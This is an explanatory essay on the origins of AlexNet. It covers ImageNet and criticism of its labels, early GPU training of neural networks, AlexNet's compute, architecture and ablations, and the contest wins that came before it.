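The ImageNet challenge copied the format of PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005. From 2012, teams received 1,281,167 labeled training images and another 50,000 for checking their progress. They submitted guesses for 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers kept secret. No category could contain another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both appear. PASCAL VOC had a single category for dogs, whereas the 2012 challenge had 120 breeds, which a program could tell apart only by fine detail.

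AlexNet's 15.3% error in 2012 came from an entry trained on additional ImageNet pictures from outside the challenge. The team's best result using only the challenge's images was 16.4%.

### A dataset for any method

The 2009 paper demonstrates ImageNet with three applications, none of which uses a neural network. One recognized an animal by finding the most similar pictures in the collection. It worked better with clean images than with raw search results, and better with whole categories than with 100 images from each. So a larger dataset already helped simple methods of the time.

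The winners of the first two challenges used hand-designed features, which are fixed rules for turning an image into numbers. One of these, SIFT, describes a small patch by the directions in which its brightness changes. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the 2010 winner, a team led by the electronics company NEC, fed SIFT and a second hand-designed feature into a support vector machine. The 2011 winner, Xerox's European research center, compressed long numerical summaries of images and trained a separate linear classifier for each category.

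In systems like these, people choose the features, and the labeled images mainly set the weights of the final classifier. More photographs cannot improve SIFT itself. In AlexNet every layer learned from the labels, so extra examples could improve the features as well. This is a good reason to think ImageNet helped neural networks more than their rivals, although its makers had not planned it that way. Li and Deng put the return of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes". They also note that few researchers ever used the hierarchy of concepts, which the 2009 paper had presented as one of ImageNet's main strengths. AlexNet did not use it either, and treated its 1,000 labels as unrelated.

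### How much more data helps

For five years after AlexNet, networks and processors grew while the standard training set stayed at about a million images. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tested what a larger one would do. They used an internal Google collection of 300 million images, which a program had labeled from web signals and user feedback. About 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained a convolutional network of 101 layers on 10, 30, 100 or all 300 million images, then trained it further to find and name the objects in a photograph. The score rose roughly as

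score = a + b · log₁₀(number of images),

which means that every tenfold increase in data added the same amount, b. Going from 10 to 100 million images helped as much as going from 100 million to a billion would, if the pattern continued. On a standard test, a network that had first trained on ImageNet scored 34.3 out of 100, and one that had trained on the 300 million images scored 36.7. Larger networks gained more. The number of categories hardly mattered, because 30 million images with about 1,000 kinds of label did almost as well as 30 million with 18,000.

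The experiment did not, however, separate the effect of more data from that of more computation. Each network went through its images four times, so the one with 300 million did 30 times as much training as the one with 10 million, which may explain some of the gain. But Sun and colleagues thought they had underestimated the benefit of more data, because they had borrowed their training settings from work on a million images and had no time to tune them. Training on the full set took two months on 50 graphics processors.

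Later measurements partly confirm the pattern. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth with Instagram pictures in 2018. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes increasing the training set from 300 million to 3 billion images while keeping the network the same size. The larger set gave a better network even before training had completed one pass through the smaller set, so the benefit did not come only from repeating images less often.

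Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, used far more data and kept computation fixed. They trained models on 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs of images and web text. Each model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest dataset was used 100 times. The largest model's error on ImageNet fell from 29.6% to 25.6% with the first tenfold increase in data, but only to 24.9% with the second. These results fit a logarithm poorly and fit a power law better, error = αx⁻ᶜ + ε, where x is the amount of data and ε is the level at which the error flattens out.

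The results were different when the model had to guess where in the world a household photograph came from. The error fell by about the same amount each time, from 64.6% to 59.1% and then to 53.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute gains of this kind partly to rare concepts, which only a huge dataset contains often enough for a model to learn. Common objects seem to need less data.

None of these experiments covers the increase that mattered in 2012, from tens of thousands of images to a million. Extending Sun and colleagues' line back to that range would be a guess. Their result also raises doubt about whether the voting system was needed, since a network can evidently learn well from hundreds of millions of labels even when a fifth of them are wrong. But it doesn't show whether AlexNet could have learned well from a million such labels.

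### Criticism of the categories

ImageNet's makers had to decide which categories exist and what counts as an example of each. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen examined how the full collection classified people. The categories included racist and sexist slurs, as well as "failure" and "loser". A photograph of a woman asleep in an airplane seat was labeled "snob". ImageNet had inherited these words from WordNet, and its makers had taken the pictures from the web without asking the people in them. Crawford and Paglen argue that a training set is political at every level, from the overall scheme of categories to each labeled image.

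*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* objects more broadly that ImageNet's makers treated the content of a picture as a fact anyone can see at a glance, and so treated workers as interchangeable and settled their disagreements by vote. The objection to voting is much stronger for "snob" than for "strawberry", because people from different places will mostly agree about strawberries, but a photograph can't show that someone is a snob, however many workers vote that it does. ImageNet's makers also never disclosed what they paid these workers.

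The maintainers accepted a good part of the criticism. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li and Deng, reviewed all 2,832 categories of people. They judged 1,593 potentially offensive and planned to remove them. Of the other 1,239, they found only 158 that a photograph can show. The voting system should have kept most of the rest nearly empty, but it had let more than a thousand through.

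This had little effect on AlexNet's result, because the challenge included just three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But Yang and colleagues cite studies which found that most of the challenge's images came from Europe and the United States, and that networks trained on them did worse on pictures from elsewhere. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) describes how Beyer and colleagues relabeled the 50,000 validation images in 2020 and concluded that many of the reported gains in accuracy reflected peculiarities of the dataset rather than better methods. ImageNet was a component that anyone could use, but it also shaped what the networks learned and what the field counted as progress.

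Cleaning a dataset also involves choices. A common way to improve quality is to use an existing model to keep only the image-text pairs that match well. When Wang and colleagues did this, the data became less culturally diverse.

Corrections to a dataset also spread slowly once other people have built on it. ImageNet's maintainers released a cleaned version of the full dataset in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular software library, 20 of which dated from after that release, and found only one that used the cleaned version. Most of the others had trained on the challenge images, which the cleaning barely changed, but 24 had used the full 2011 version, which the official website no longer offered.

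## How did graphics processors come to train neural networks?

Researchers had been running neural networks on graphics cards meant for video games since at least 2004, years before AlexNet was built. At first, they did this by expressing the arithmetic as operations for drawing an image.

### Why one chip suits both jobs

Fast three-dimensional graphics began on expensive workstations and reached ordinary computers through games. By 2005 high-end cards cost $200 to $500 because manufacturers produced them for a mass market, as Steinkraus, Buck and Simard explain in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005). The cards had also become programmable. Game developers could load a small program, called a pixel shader, that calculated the color of each pixel, which let them draw more realistic surfaces. Because the card represents colors as numbers, a shader could compute other things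 too.

A scene in a game consists of triangles, and the graphics card runs the same program, called a shader, for every pixel in a triangle. The shader mostly multiplies and adds. It sets only the value of its own pixel, so the card can compute the pixels in any order, or many at once. The same is true of the neurons in a layer of a neural network. Each neuron's total is a series of multiplications and additions, and although the layers must be computed in order, no neuron depends on another in the same layer. AlexNet's last layer has 1,000 neurons, so a batch of 128 photographs requires 128,000 independent totals.

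Matrix multiplication expresses all the totals of a layer at once:

M = WX + B

Each row of W holds one neuron's weights, each column of X holds one example, and B holds the constants that some neurons add. Suppose two neurons have the weights (1, 2) and (0, −1), and the two examples are (3, 1) and (2, 5). Without constants, the first neuron's totals are 5 and 12, and the second's are −1 and −5. Four processors could each compute one of these numbers without communicating.

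The CPU (central processing unit), which runs a computer's ordinary programs, is less suited to this because it uses many of its transistors to manage the order of instructions and to store recent data for quick access. A GPU uses more of its transistors for arithmetic, as Raina, Madhavan and Ng point out in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). Their Nvidia GTX 280 card had 240 small cores, while the CPU in the same computer had two.

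Not every learning method fits this design. Steinkraus and colleagues rejected support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods for the GPU because these methods read from memory too often. Neural networks suited the card as long as their weights stayed on it. Cheap gaming hardware therefore gave neural networks an advantage over support vector machines, which had displaced them in the 1990s. The advantage was limited, since Raina and colleagues cite a 2008 paper that put support vector machines on GPUs.

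### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

In *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004), Oh and Jung used a graphics card to find text in images. Their network used a window of 11 by 11 pixels to classify a pixel as text or not. They stored the weights as one texture (an image that a game would normally wrap around an object) and the inputs as another. The card then drew a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the shader multiplied row i of the weights by column j of the inputs and output the result, one neuron's total, as the pixel's color. Another round of drawing applied the neuron's S-shaped curve to the total.

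This took about a twentieth of the time that a CPU needed. Almost 90% of that time went into creating the textures, and the arithmetic alone was nearly 200 times faster than the whole job on the CPU. But the experiment only sped up running a trained network. Oh and Jung left learning methods suited to GPUs for further research.

Steinkraus and colleagues took that step the next year. Training a handwriting recognizer could take three weeks or more, and Patrice Simard's group at Microsoft wanted faster hardware. Steinkraus and colleagues warned that using special chips for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster". The chips were expensive, came with poor software and went out of date within a few years. Gaming graphics cards avoided most of these problems because a new generation came out regularly and ran existing programs faster.

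They trained a two-layer network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using about twenty shaders for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. Computing a neuron's total was awkward because a shader can't pass a partial sum to the pixel next to it, so they had to multiply the numbers in one round of drawing and add up the products over several more.

Low precision was also a problem. A card from ATI trained the network up to seven times faster than a basic CPU program, but the network made about twice as many errors. The card stored numbers with a 16-bit mantissa (the part that holds the significant digits), so a weight near 1 could change only in steps of roughly 0.000015. Rounding removed the many training corrections that were smaller than that. An Nvidia card with more precise arithmetic matched the CPU's accuracy and was up to 3.3 times faster.

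Convolutional networks needed another trick because a small filter requires many short sums, which computers handle less efficiently than a few big operations. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, turned each convolutional layer into one matrix multiplication by copying the pixels under each filter position into a row of a table. In the earlier example of a 5-by-5 filter on a 32-by-32 image, the table has 784 rows and 25 columns, so it holds 19,600 numbers, although the image has only 1,024 pixels. This wastes memory, but it let them use existing fast programs for multiplying matrices. On character recognition, their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than an ordinary CPU program.

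### CUDA and larger networks

Until 2007, programmers had to translate every GPU calculation into graphics operations, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues recall in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write GPU programs in a language similar to the widely used language C. CUDA divides a job into thousands of threads, each doing a small part of the work. Threads in the same group share a small, very fast memory and can wait for each other, so they can compute a sum together, which pixel shaders could not do.

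Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was still slow, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large chunks. They trained deep belief networks, the kind behind the 2006 revival, but only in the layer-by-layer stage, which does not use backpropagation. For a layer with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes. The CPU took almost 35 hours, about 73 times as long. The earlier deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues list had fewer than 4 million weights in total.

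The factor was only 13 for the smallest layer they tried. They attribute the difference to the GPU's ability to divide large matrices among many cores, but their timings suggest that this explains less than half of it. From the smallest layer to the largest, the GPU's time per weight fell by about 40%, while the CPU's more than tripled. The factor of 70 therefore partly reflects the CPU program's slowdown on large layers.

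Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss research institute IDSIA tested whether plain backpropagation failed in deep networks or just needed more training time. Their networks were fully connected, without convolution or pretraining, and used a version of the older tanh function. The best had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. After 114.5 hours of training on a GTX 280, it misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Its 0.35% error rate beat the previous record of 0.39%, set by a convolutional network with pretraining.

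The card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than a four-core CPU, which would have needed about six months to train the same network. This is good evidence that a lack of computing power, and not just vanishing gradients, had held deep networks back. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

Their network also needed a lot of data. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so they rotated, stretched and warped every digit in a new way before each pass, partly to imitate the trembling of a hand. The network rarely saw exactly the same image twice. Altering photographs also helps, but a network can't learn what a whippet looks like from altered pictures of a husky.

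All these speedups depend on how good the CPU program was. Steinkraus and colleagues also tried a library that Intel had tuned for its own processors, which alone made CPU training 2.2 times faster. Chellapilla and colleagues made their CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times faster by improving its code. The last column divides the GPU speedups by these factors to give a fairer comparison.

| Experiment | Work done on the GPU | Speedup over a basic or undescribed CPU program | Speedup over a tuned CPU program |
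|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung | Running a small network that finds text | about 20 | not given |
| Steinkraus and colleagues | Training a two-layer network on digits | up to 3.3 | up to 1.5 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Convolutional networks for characters | 3.1–4.1 | about 1.3 |
| Raina and colleagues | Training single layers of deep belief networks | not given | 13–73 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | Training deep, fully connected networks on digits | 40 | not given |

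Before CUDA, a good CPU program came close to matching a GPU at training. The comparison is a little unfair to the GPUs, because Nvidia and ATI had not published the details programmers needed to tune code for them. The first GPU dates from 1999, but GPUs arguably became a component for training large networks only between 2007 and 2009.

### How much computation AlexNet took

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a simple formula:

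training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × passes through the data × number of examples

The factor of 3 is there because each weight takes one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, as in the small network worked by hand earlier.

One photograph takes AlexNet about 1.43 billion operations forward, if additions and multiplications count separately. With 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, the whole training run took

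1.43 × 10⁹ × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Each of the two GTX 580 cards could in theory do 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. Over a run of about 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, the most they could have done is

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

AlexNet used about 31% of this. Some loss is unavoidable, since the cores sit idle while waiting for data. If each card was 40 times faster than a four-core CPU, as in the experiment by Cireşan and colleagues, a single CPU would have needed more than a year to train the network. This estimate is rough, because both kinds of chip had improved by 2012 and the networks were different.

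AlexNet's total was not exceptional for its time. Epoch AI lists two language models from June 2007 that took 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Neither was a neural network, and they used 400 and 1,500 processors respectively. An organization with a large data center could therefore do this much arithmetic five years before AlexNet. GPUs let two graduate students do it with two cards that had cost about $500 each at launch.

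### Chips designed for networks

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with improvements in computer chips. From the early 2010s it doubled about every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year instead of about 50%. Developers achieved this partly by using more chips. In Epoch AI's list, a convolutional network from Cireşan's institute used four processors in 2011, a Google network used 800 in 2016, and a language model from Meta used 16,384 in 2024.

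Customers on this scale made it worthwhile to design chips for neural networks, the kind of project that Steinkraus and colleagues had warned against. Google developed its tensor processing unit, or TPU, more than a decade ago for its own speech recognition and translation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). It now sells TPUs to nearly 100 customers. Nvidia kept the GPU but added tensor cores, circuits specialized for multiplying small matrices. Nvidia, which once sold researchers chips developed for gaming, reported in November 2026 that data centers had brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue, or 93%.

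Designers now adapt chips to changes in neural networks. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the latest design as a response to new kinds of language model, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each input. This generation has separate chips for training (the TPU 8t) and for running finished models (the TPU 8i). A single chip for both would have circuits that took up space and power but sat unused much of the time, as ServeTheHome (2026) explains in its coverage of the Hot Chips conference.

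The designers have also given up much precision for speed. In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues found 24 bits per number too few for training. Newer chips can compute with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* rates the TPU 8t at 12.6 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second and Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin chip at 35 × 10¹⁵. Some steps of training need more precision, so the TPU mixes 4-bit numbers with more precise ones. Google links up to 9,600 of the training chips into one system. At its peak rate, that system would need about four milliseconds to do as many operations as AlexNet's whole training run, although in 4-bit arithmetic instead of AlexNet's 32-bit.

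## How did AlexNet join the parts, and what in it was new?

Others had already combined three of AlexNet's four components before Krizhevsky turned to ImageNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a fast GPU program for convolutional networks that learned all their features from labeled examples. According to Hsu, a network from the same group won four image recognition contests that year, though on smaller datasets. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call their layout somewhat similar to that group's. They added ImageNet, but a network large enough to learn 1,000 kinds of object took very long to train and overfitted. Most of what was recent in AlexNet addressed one of these two problems.

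### The eight layers

AlexNet has eight layers with weights, compared with five in LeCun's LeNet, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional. Layer 1 moves 96 filters across a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, four pixels at a time. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and it produces a map of 55 by 55 numbers showing where its pattern occurs. After training, these filters detected colored blobs, and edges and stripes of various widths and orientations. The next four layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

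After layers 1, 2 and 5, a step called max-pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest number in each small square. This leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The last three layers are fully connected, which means that each neuron has a separate weight for every number it receives. The final layer computes one total x for each of the 1,000 labels, and the network turns these totals into probabilities:

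pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(x₁₀₀₀))

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

The layer sizes in the table come from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The number of weights follows from the size and number of the filters, and the number of multiplications also depends on how many positions the network applies the filters to.

| Layer | Filters or neurons | Output | Weights | Multiplications per photograph |
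|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 | 105 million |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 | 224 million |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 | 150 million |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 | 112 million |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 | 75 million |
| 6 | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 37,748,736 | 38 million |
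| 7 | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 17 million |
| 8 | 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 4 million |

The convolutional layers have about 2.3 million weights and the fully connected layers 58.6 million, for a total of about 61 million. (The third convolutional layer has about 1.5% of the parameters, although Krizhevsky and colleagues write that no convolutional layer has more than 1%.) Yet the convolutional layers do 92% of the multiplications, because the network uses each filter at hundreds or thousands of positions.

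Training time depended mostly on convolution, so Krizhevsky wrote his own convolution code to shorten it. Overfitting came mostly from the fully connected layers, especially the sixth, which has 62% of the weights. The team used dropout to reduce it, but only in layers 6 and 7.

Each of the two graphics cards had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of every layer on each card. The cards exchanged data only at certain layers. A filter in layer 3 receives all 256 maps from layer 2, but a filter in layer 2, 4 or 5 receives only the maps on its own card. The table therefore lists a depth of 48 instead of 96 for layer 2 filters. As a result of the split, the filters in layer 1 specialized in every training run, with one card's filters mostly ignoring color and the other's mostly responding to it.

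### The contest result

The Toronto team entered the 2012 challenge as SuperVision. A single network of this design had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the validation images. Krizhevsky and colleagues used these images because the test labels were secret, but they found that the error on the two sets was almost the same. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered the error to 16.4%.

For the winning entry, the team also used ImageNet's full release from the fall of 2011, which had 15 million images in 22,000 categories. They trained two networks on the full release, then trained them further on the challenge images. Averaging their predictions with those of the five networks trained only on the challenge images gave an error rate of 15.3%. One network trained on both sets had an error rate of 16.6% by itself, almost as good as the five together, though it also had an additional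 convolutional layer.

Averaging five networks therefore removed 1.8 points of error, and adding the two networks with extra training data removed another 1.1. Neither step was necessary to win, since the single network's error was already 8 points below the runner-up's 26.2%. The runner-up, the University of Tokyo's ISI team, also combined several classifiers, each using a different hand-designed feature. In ImageNet's official results, the next two teams used similar features and had error rates of 27.0% and 27.1%, so the best systems with hand-designed features were within a point of each other.

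SuperVision also did better than ISI on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to the organizers' analysis on the ImageNet site. In a second task, which required a program to locate the object as well as name it, SuperVision's error was 33.5% and the next-best team's was 50.0%.

### The recent ingredients

Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 challenge, because its test labels were public. AlexNet's error there was 37.5% with one guess and 17.0% with five. They report how much several of their choices reduced the error:

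| Choice | Reduction in top-1 error (points) | Reduction in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, instead of one card with half as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalization | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test photograph | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Random changes of color during training | over 1 | not given |
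| Rectified linear units | not given | not given |
| Random crops and mirror images during training | not given | not given |
| Dropout | not given | not given |

The three techniques without a figure are probably the most important. Krizhevsky and colleagues rank rectified linear units first among the unusual features of the design and write that the network overfitted substantially without the random crops or without dropout.

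**Rectified linear units.** The function max(0, x) has a third possible source besides Fukushima's 1969 paper and Nair and Hinton's 2010 paper. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), whose authors include the whole AlexNet team, cites a 2009 paper by Kevin Jarrett and others.

The sixfold gain in speed over tanh was measured on a four-layer network reaching 25% training error on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. This shows how fast the network fits its training pictures, but the effect on its accuracy with new ones may be small. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced an S-shaped function with max(0, x) in a network for MNIST digits, the test error fell only from 1.35% to 1.25%.

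A rectified unit never learns if its total is negative for every example, because its slope is then always zero. AlexNet's builders reduced this risk by starting many units with a constant of 1 added to their totals.

**Dropout** switches off half the neurons in a layer at random for each training example, so each example effectively trains a different network, although all these networks share their weights. After training, all the neurons are active, twice as many as before, so each output in that layer is halved. This approximates the average prediction of all the networks. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues argue in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) that dropout also stops neurons from relying on particular partners to correct their mistakes. They compare it to a theory that sexual reproduction is useful because it breaks up sets of genes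 that work only together.

Dropout had precursors too. Srivastava and colleagues cite work from 2008 by Pascal Vincent and others, who added noise to a network's inputs and trained it to reconstruct the originals. Dropout extended the idea to hidden neurons and to training with labels.

The best evidence of dropout's effect on ImageNet accuracy is in a paper Hinton and colleagues released in July 2012, three months before the contest result. Their network's top-1 error on the 2010 challenge was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The version without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly. The researchers explain this in an appendix, but in the main text they present the two versions as the same network. The 6.2-point difference is therefore the joint effect of dropout and the layers it made usable. It may also overstate the benefit, because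 the team had chosen the design that worked best with dropout.

Srivastava and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on house numbers from Google Street View. Adding dropout only to the fully connected layers, as in AlexNet, reduced the error from 3.95% to 3.02%.

**Data augmentation.** Making altered copies of training images was an established technique, and Cireşan's group had relied on it for digits. AlexNet trained on random 224-by-224-pixel squares cut from 256-by-256-pixel photographs, with half of the squares mirrored. Krizhevsky and colleagues count this as 2,048 versions of each photograph, though the versions are very similar. Without these extra images, they would have had to use much smaller networks.

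They also shifted the colors of each photograph along the directions in which colors varied most across the training set, since lighting does not change what an object is. All of this added almost no time, because the CPU prepared the next batch while the graphics cards trained on the current one.

**Response normalization.** This step lowers a neuron's output when neurons for other filters respond strongly at the same position. If a is the original output, the new one is

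b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75,

where S is the sum of the squared outputs of five neighboring filters, including the neuron's own. If all five outputs are small, the network divides a by about 1.68. If one neighbor has an output of 100, S is about 10,000 and the divisor rises to 2.28, so b is about a quarter lower. The order of the filters is arbitrary, so it is a matter of chance which ones compete.

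**Overlapping pooling.** Earlier networks usually divided each map into separate squares for pooling. AlexNet used squares three positions wide and spaced two apart, so neighboring squares overlapped. This small change to an old step had a small effect.

Later networks kept some of these techniques. Clarifai, the company that won in 2013, used random crops, mirror images and dropout, according to QData's slides *ImageNet LSVRC 2010 2015* (2016). Rectified linear units remained standard in image networks for years. But most designers replaced response normalization with batch normalization, a 2015 method that rescales each neuron's totals using their average and spread over a batch. According to lecture notes from Imperial College London, the large filters in layer 1 turned out to be unnecessary, and the split across two cards was mostly a historical accident.

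### Making it work

A list of techniques leaves out most of the work of building AlexNet. Krizhevsky had been writing GPU code for convolution since at least May 2010. He reports on his personal page that an early network with one convolutional layer ran about 140 times faster on a GTX 280 card than a C program did on a CPU. He adds that the gap would probably be smaller if Intel wrote a good convolution routine for its chips. The early code was fast only for certain image and filter sizes.

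His next version, *cuda-convnet*, was several times faster. He created the project in June 2011 and made it public. It could run layers connected in almost any arrangement, so users could try a new design by editing a description of the network instead of rewriting GPU code. It includes separate GPU programs for computing a filter's outputs, the gradients for its inputs and the gradients for its weights. Without fast versions of all three, a network could not have trained on ImageNet in a week.

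The software also included a test that checked backpropagation's slopes against numerical estimates. Such tests are useful because a network with slightly wrong slopes often still learns, but less well, and it is easy to blame the method instead of the code. Even so, in July 2012 a user found that the program had been computing wrong slopes near the edges of images for contrast normalization, a relative of the response normalization in AlexNet.

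Hsu describes a year in which Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The published error rates suggest how much this helped. The July network, which ran on one card, already had rectified units, dropout, response normalization, overlapping pooling and random crops. Its top-1 error on the 2010 challenge was 42.4%, compared with 37.5% for the final network. The abstract on the conference's page for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives 39.7% for a network with 500,000 neurons instead of the final 650,000, apparently an earlier version.

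The best earlier result on these images, from two classifiers with hand-designed features, was 45.7%. So more than half of AlexNet's lead of 8.2 points came after July, when the team already had nearly all the techniques on the list. Some of this gain came from the second card, and the rest presumably from changes to the design and settings. The July network was in some ways more complicated than the final one, which dropped two of its features. Its second layer also received a shrunken copy of the photograph, and many of its filters were connected to randomly chosen maps.

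Krizhevsky and colleagues adjusted the learning rate by hand, dividing it by ten whenever the validation error stopped falling. They also shrank every weight slightly at each step, a standard way to limit overfitting, and found that this helped the network fit its training images too. They do not report how many settings they tried.

The Computer History Museum and Google released AlexNet's 2012 source code in March 2025. Google owned the code because it had bought the company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had formed, and negotiations over the release took five years. The release also required finding the right version, since many programs called AlexNet are reconstructions from the paper. The package is only about 200 kilobytes, according to *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all, released in source code* (2025). Hinton told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it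 and that Krizhevsky "made it work".

This skill was rare in 2012, but other people could soon copy what it had produced. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists convolutional networks from at least five other teams with errors between 15.2% and 16.6%. A single network from New York University, using only the challenge's images, reached 15.7%, which was better than AlexNet's average of five networks. By then these teams could read the paper and download *cuda-convnet*, and knowing that the approach worked may have helped them just as much.

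### Were the new ingredients decisive?

One argument that AlexNet contained nothing essentially new is that most of its measured techniques contributed little. Adding the four top-5 figures in the table of choices back to AlexNet's 17.0% error rate gives 21.0%, still well below the 25.7% of the best earlier method. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who had reason to stress their own inventions, later wrote that the "essential missing ingredient" was ImageNet. They gave much of the remaining credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years.

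But this calculation leaves out dropout, and the July experiment is evidence that dropout mattered. Without it, the network had a top-1 error of 48.6%, worse than the 45.7% of the best hand-designed system and slightly worse than the winner of the 2010 challenge. If that had been the team's best result, few people in computer vision would have had a reason to change methods.

It was not the best they could have done without dropout, though. If dropout and the layers it made usable were worth the same 6.2 points in the final network, AlexNet without them would have had an error of about 43.7%, still beating the earlier record, but by 2 points instead of 8. This rough estimate suggests that dropout mattered less for the victory itself than for its size, which made the result so hard to ignore.

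An older technique might have provided part of dropout's benefit. When Srivastava and colleagues tested several methods on MNIST digits, a standard penalty on large weights gave an error of 1.62%. A limit on the total size of each neuron's incoming weights, which they trace to work from 2005, gave 1.35%, and dropout combined with this limit gave 1.05%. The limit alone therefore achieved almost half of the improvement from 1.62% to 1.05%. But the July network already had such limits, with and without dropout, and on ImageNet they were evidently not enough on their own to make the two large layers usable.

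More data is another possible substitute for dropout. On MNIST, dropout's benefit first grew with the number of training images and then shrank, because a large enough dataset prevents overfitting without dropout. ImageNet had 15 million images by 2011, about twelve times as many as the challenge used. Training on all of them would have made each pass through the data about twelve times as long, whereas dropout only doubled the training time.

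Rectified units raise a different problem, because their measured benefit was faster training. A tanh network might have come close to AlexNet's accuracy given unlimited time, but in a fixed number of days the team would have had to use a smaller network, make fewer passes through the images or run fewer experiments, any of which would probably have raised the error. Replacing rectified units with tanh could therefore have a small effect on accuracy if both networks get the same number of passes, but a large one if they get the same number of days. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran neither comparison on ImageNet.

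For their other ablations, Krizhevsky and colleagues give one figure per change and do not say how much the error varies between runs that start from different random weights, so the 0.3-point improvement from overlapping pooling could be partly luck. Their comparison between one card and two is between a smaller and a larger network. They point out that it favors the smaller network, because they did not halve its last convolutional layer or its fully connected layers, which contain most of the weights.

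They also never report training AlexNet on a fraction of the challenge images, which would have needed no new code and less time than the other runs. The paper therefore has no figure for the dataset's contribution to compare with the 1.2 points for response normalization, so their view that ImageNet was the essential missing ingredient rests on informed judgment.

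## Could the parts have been joined earlier?

In 2011 Dan Cireşan's group at IDSIA, which had every component of AlexNet except ImageNet, began winning image recognition contests. These wins came close to AlexNet's but did not have the same effect. Whether the breakthrough could have come even earlier depends on the computers and photographs available in the years before, and on the opinions prevailing then.

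### The contests before AlexNet

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group, calls its network DanNet. Schmidhuber (2021) lists four contest wins in a row: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in spring 2012, and the detection of dividing cells in breast cancer tissue in September 2012.

The traffic sign contest has the best independent record. *Man vs. Computer*, by its organizers Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes how they cut 51,840 pictures of 43 kinds of sign from ten hours of video shot on German roads. They also had 32 people each classify a few hundred of the 12,630 test images, and one person, the best of eight in a trial, classify all of them.

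| Entrant | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| 25 convolutional networks, averaged (Cireşan's group) | 0.54 |
| Best person | 0.78 |
| Average person | 1.16 |
| Convolutional network from LeCun's group | 1.69 |
| 500 decision trees, voting | 3.86 |
| Linear classifier | 4.32 |

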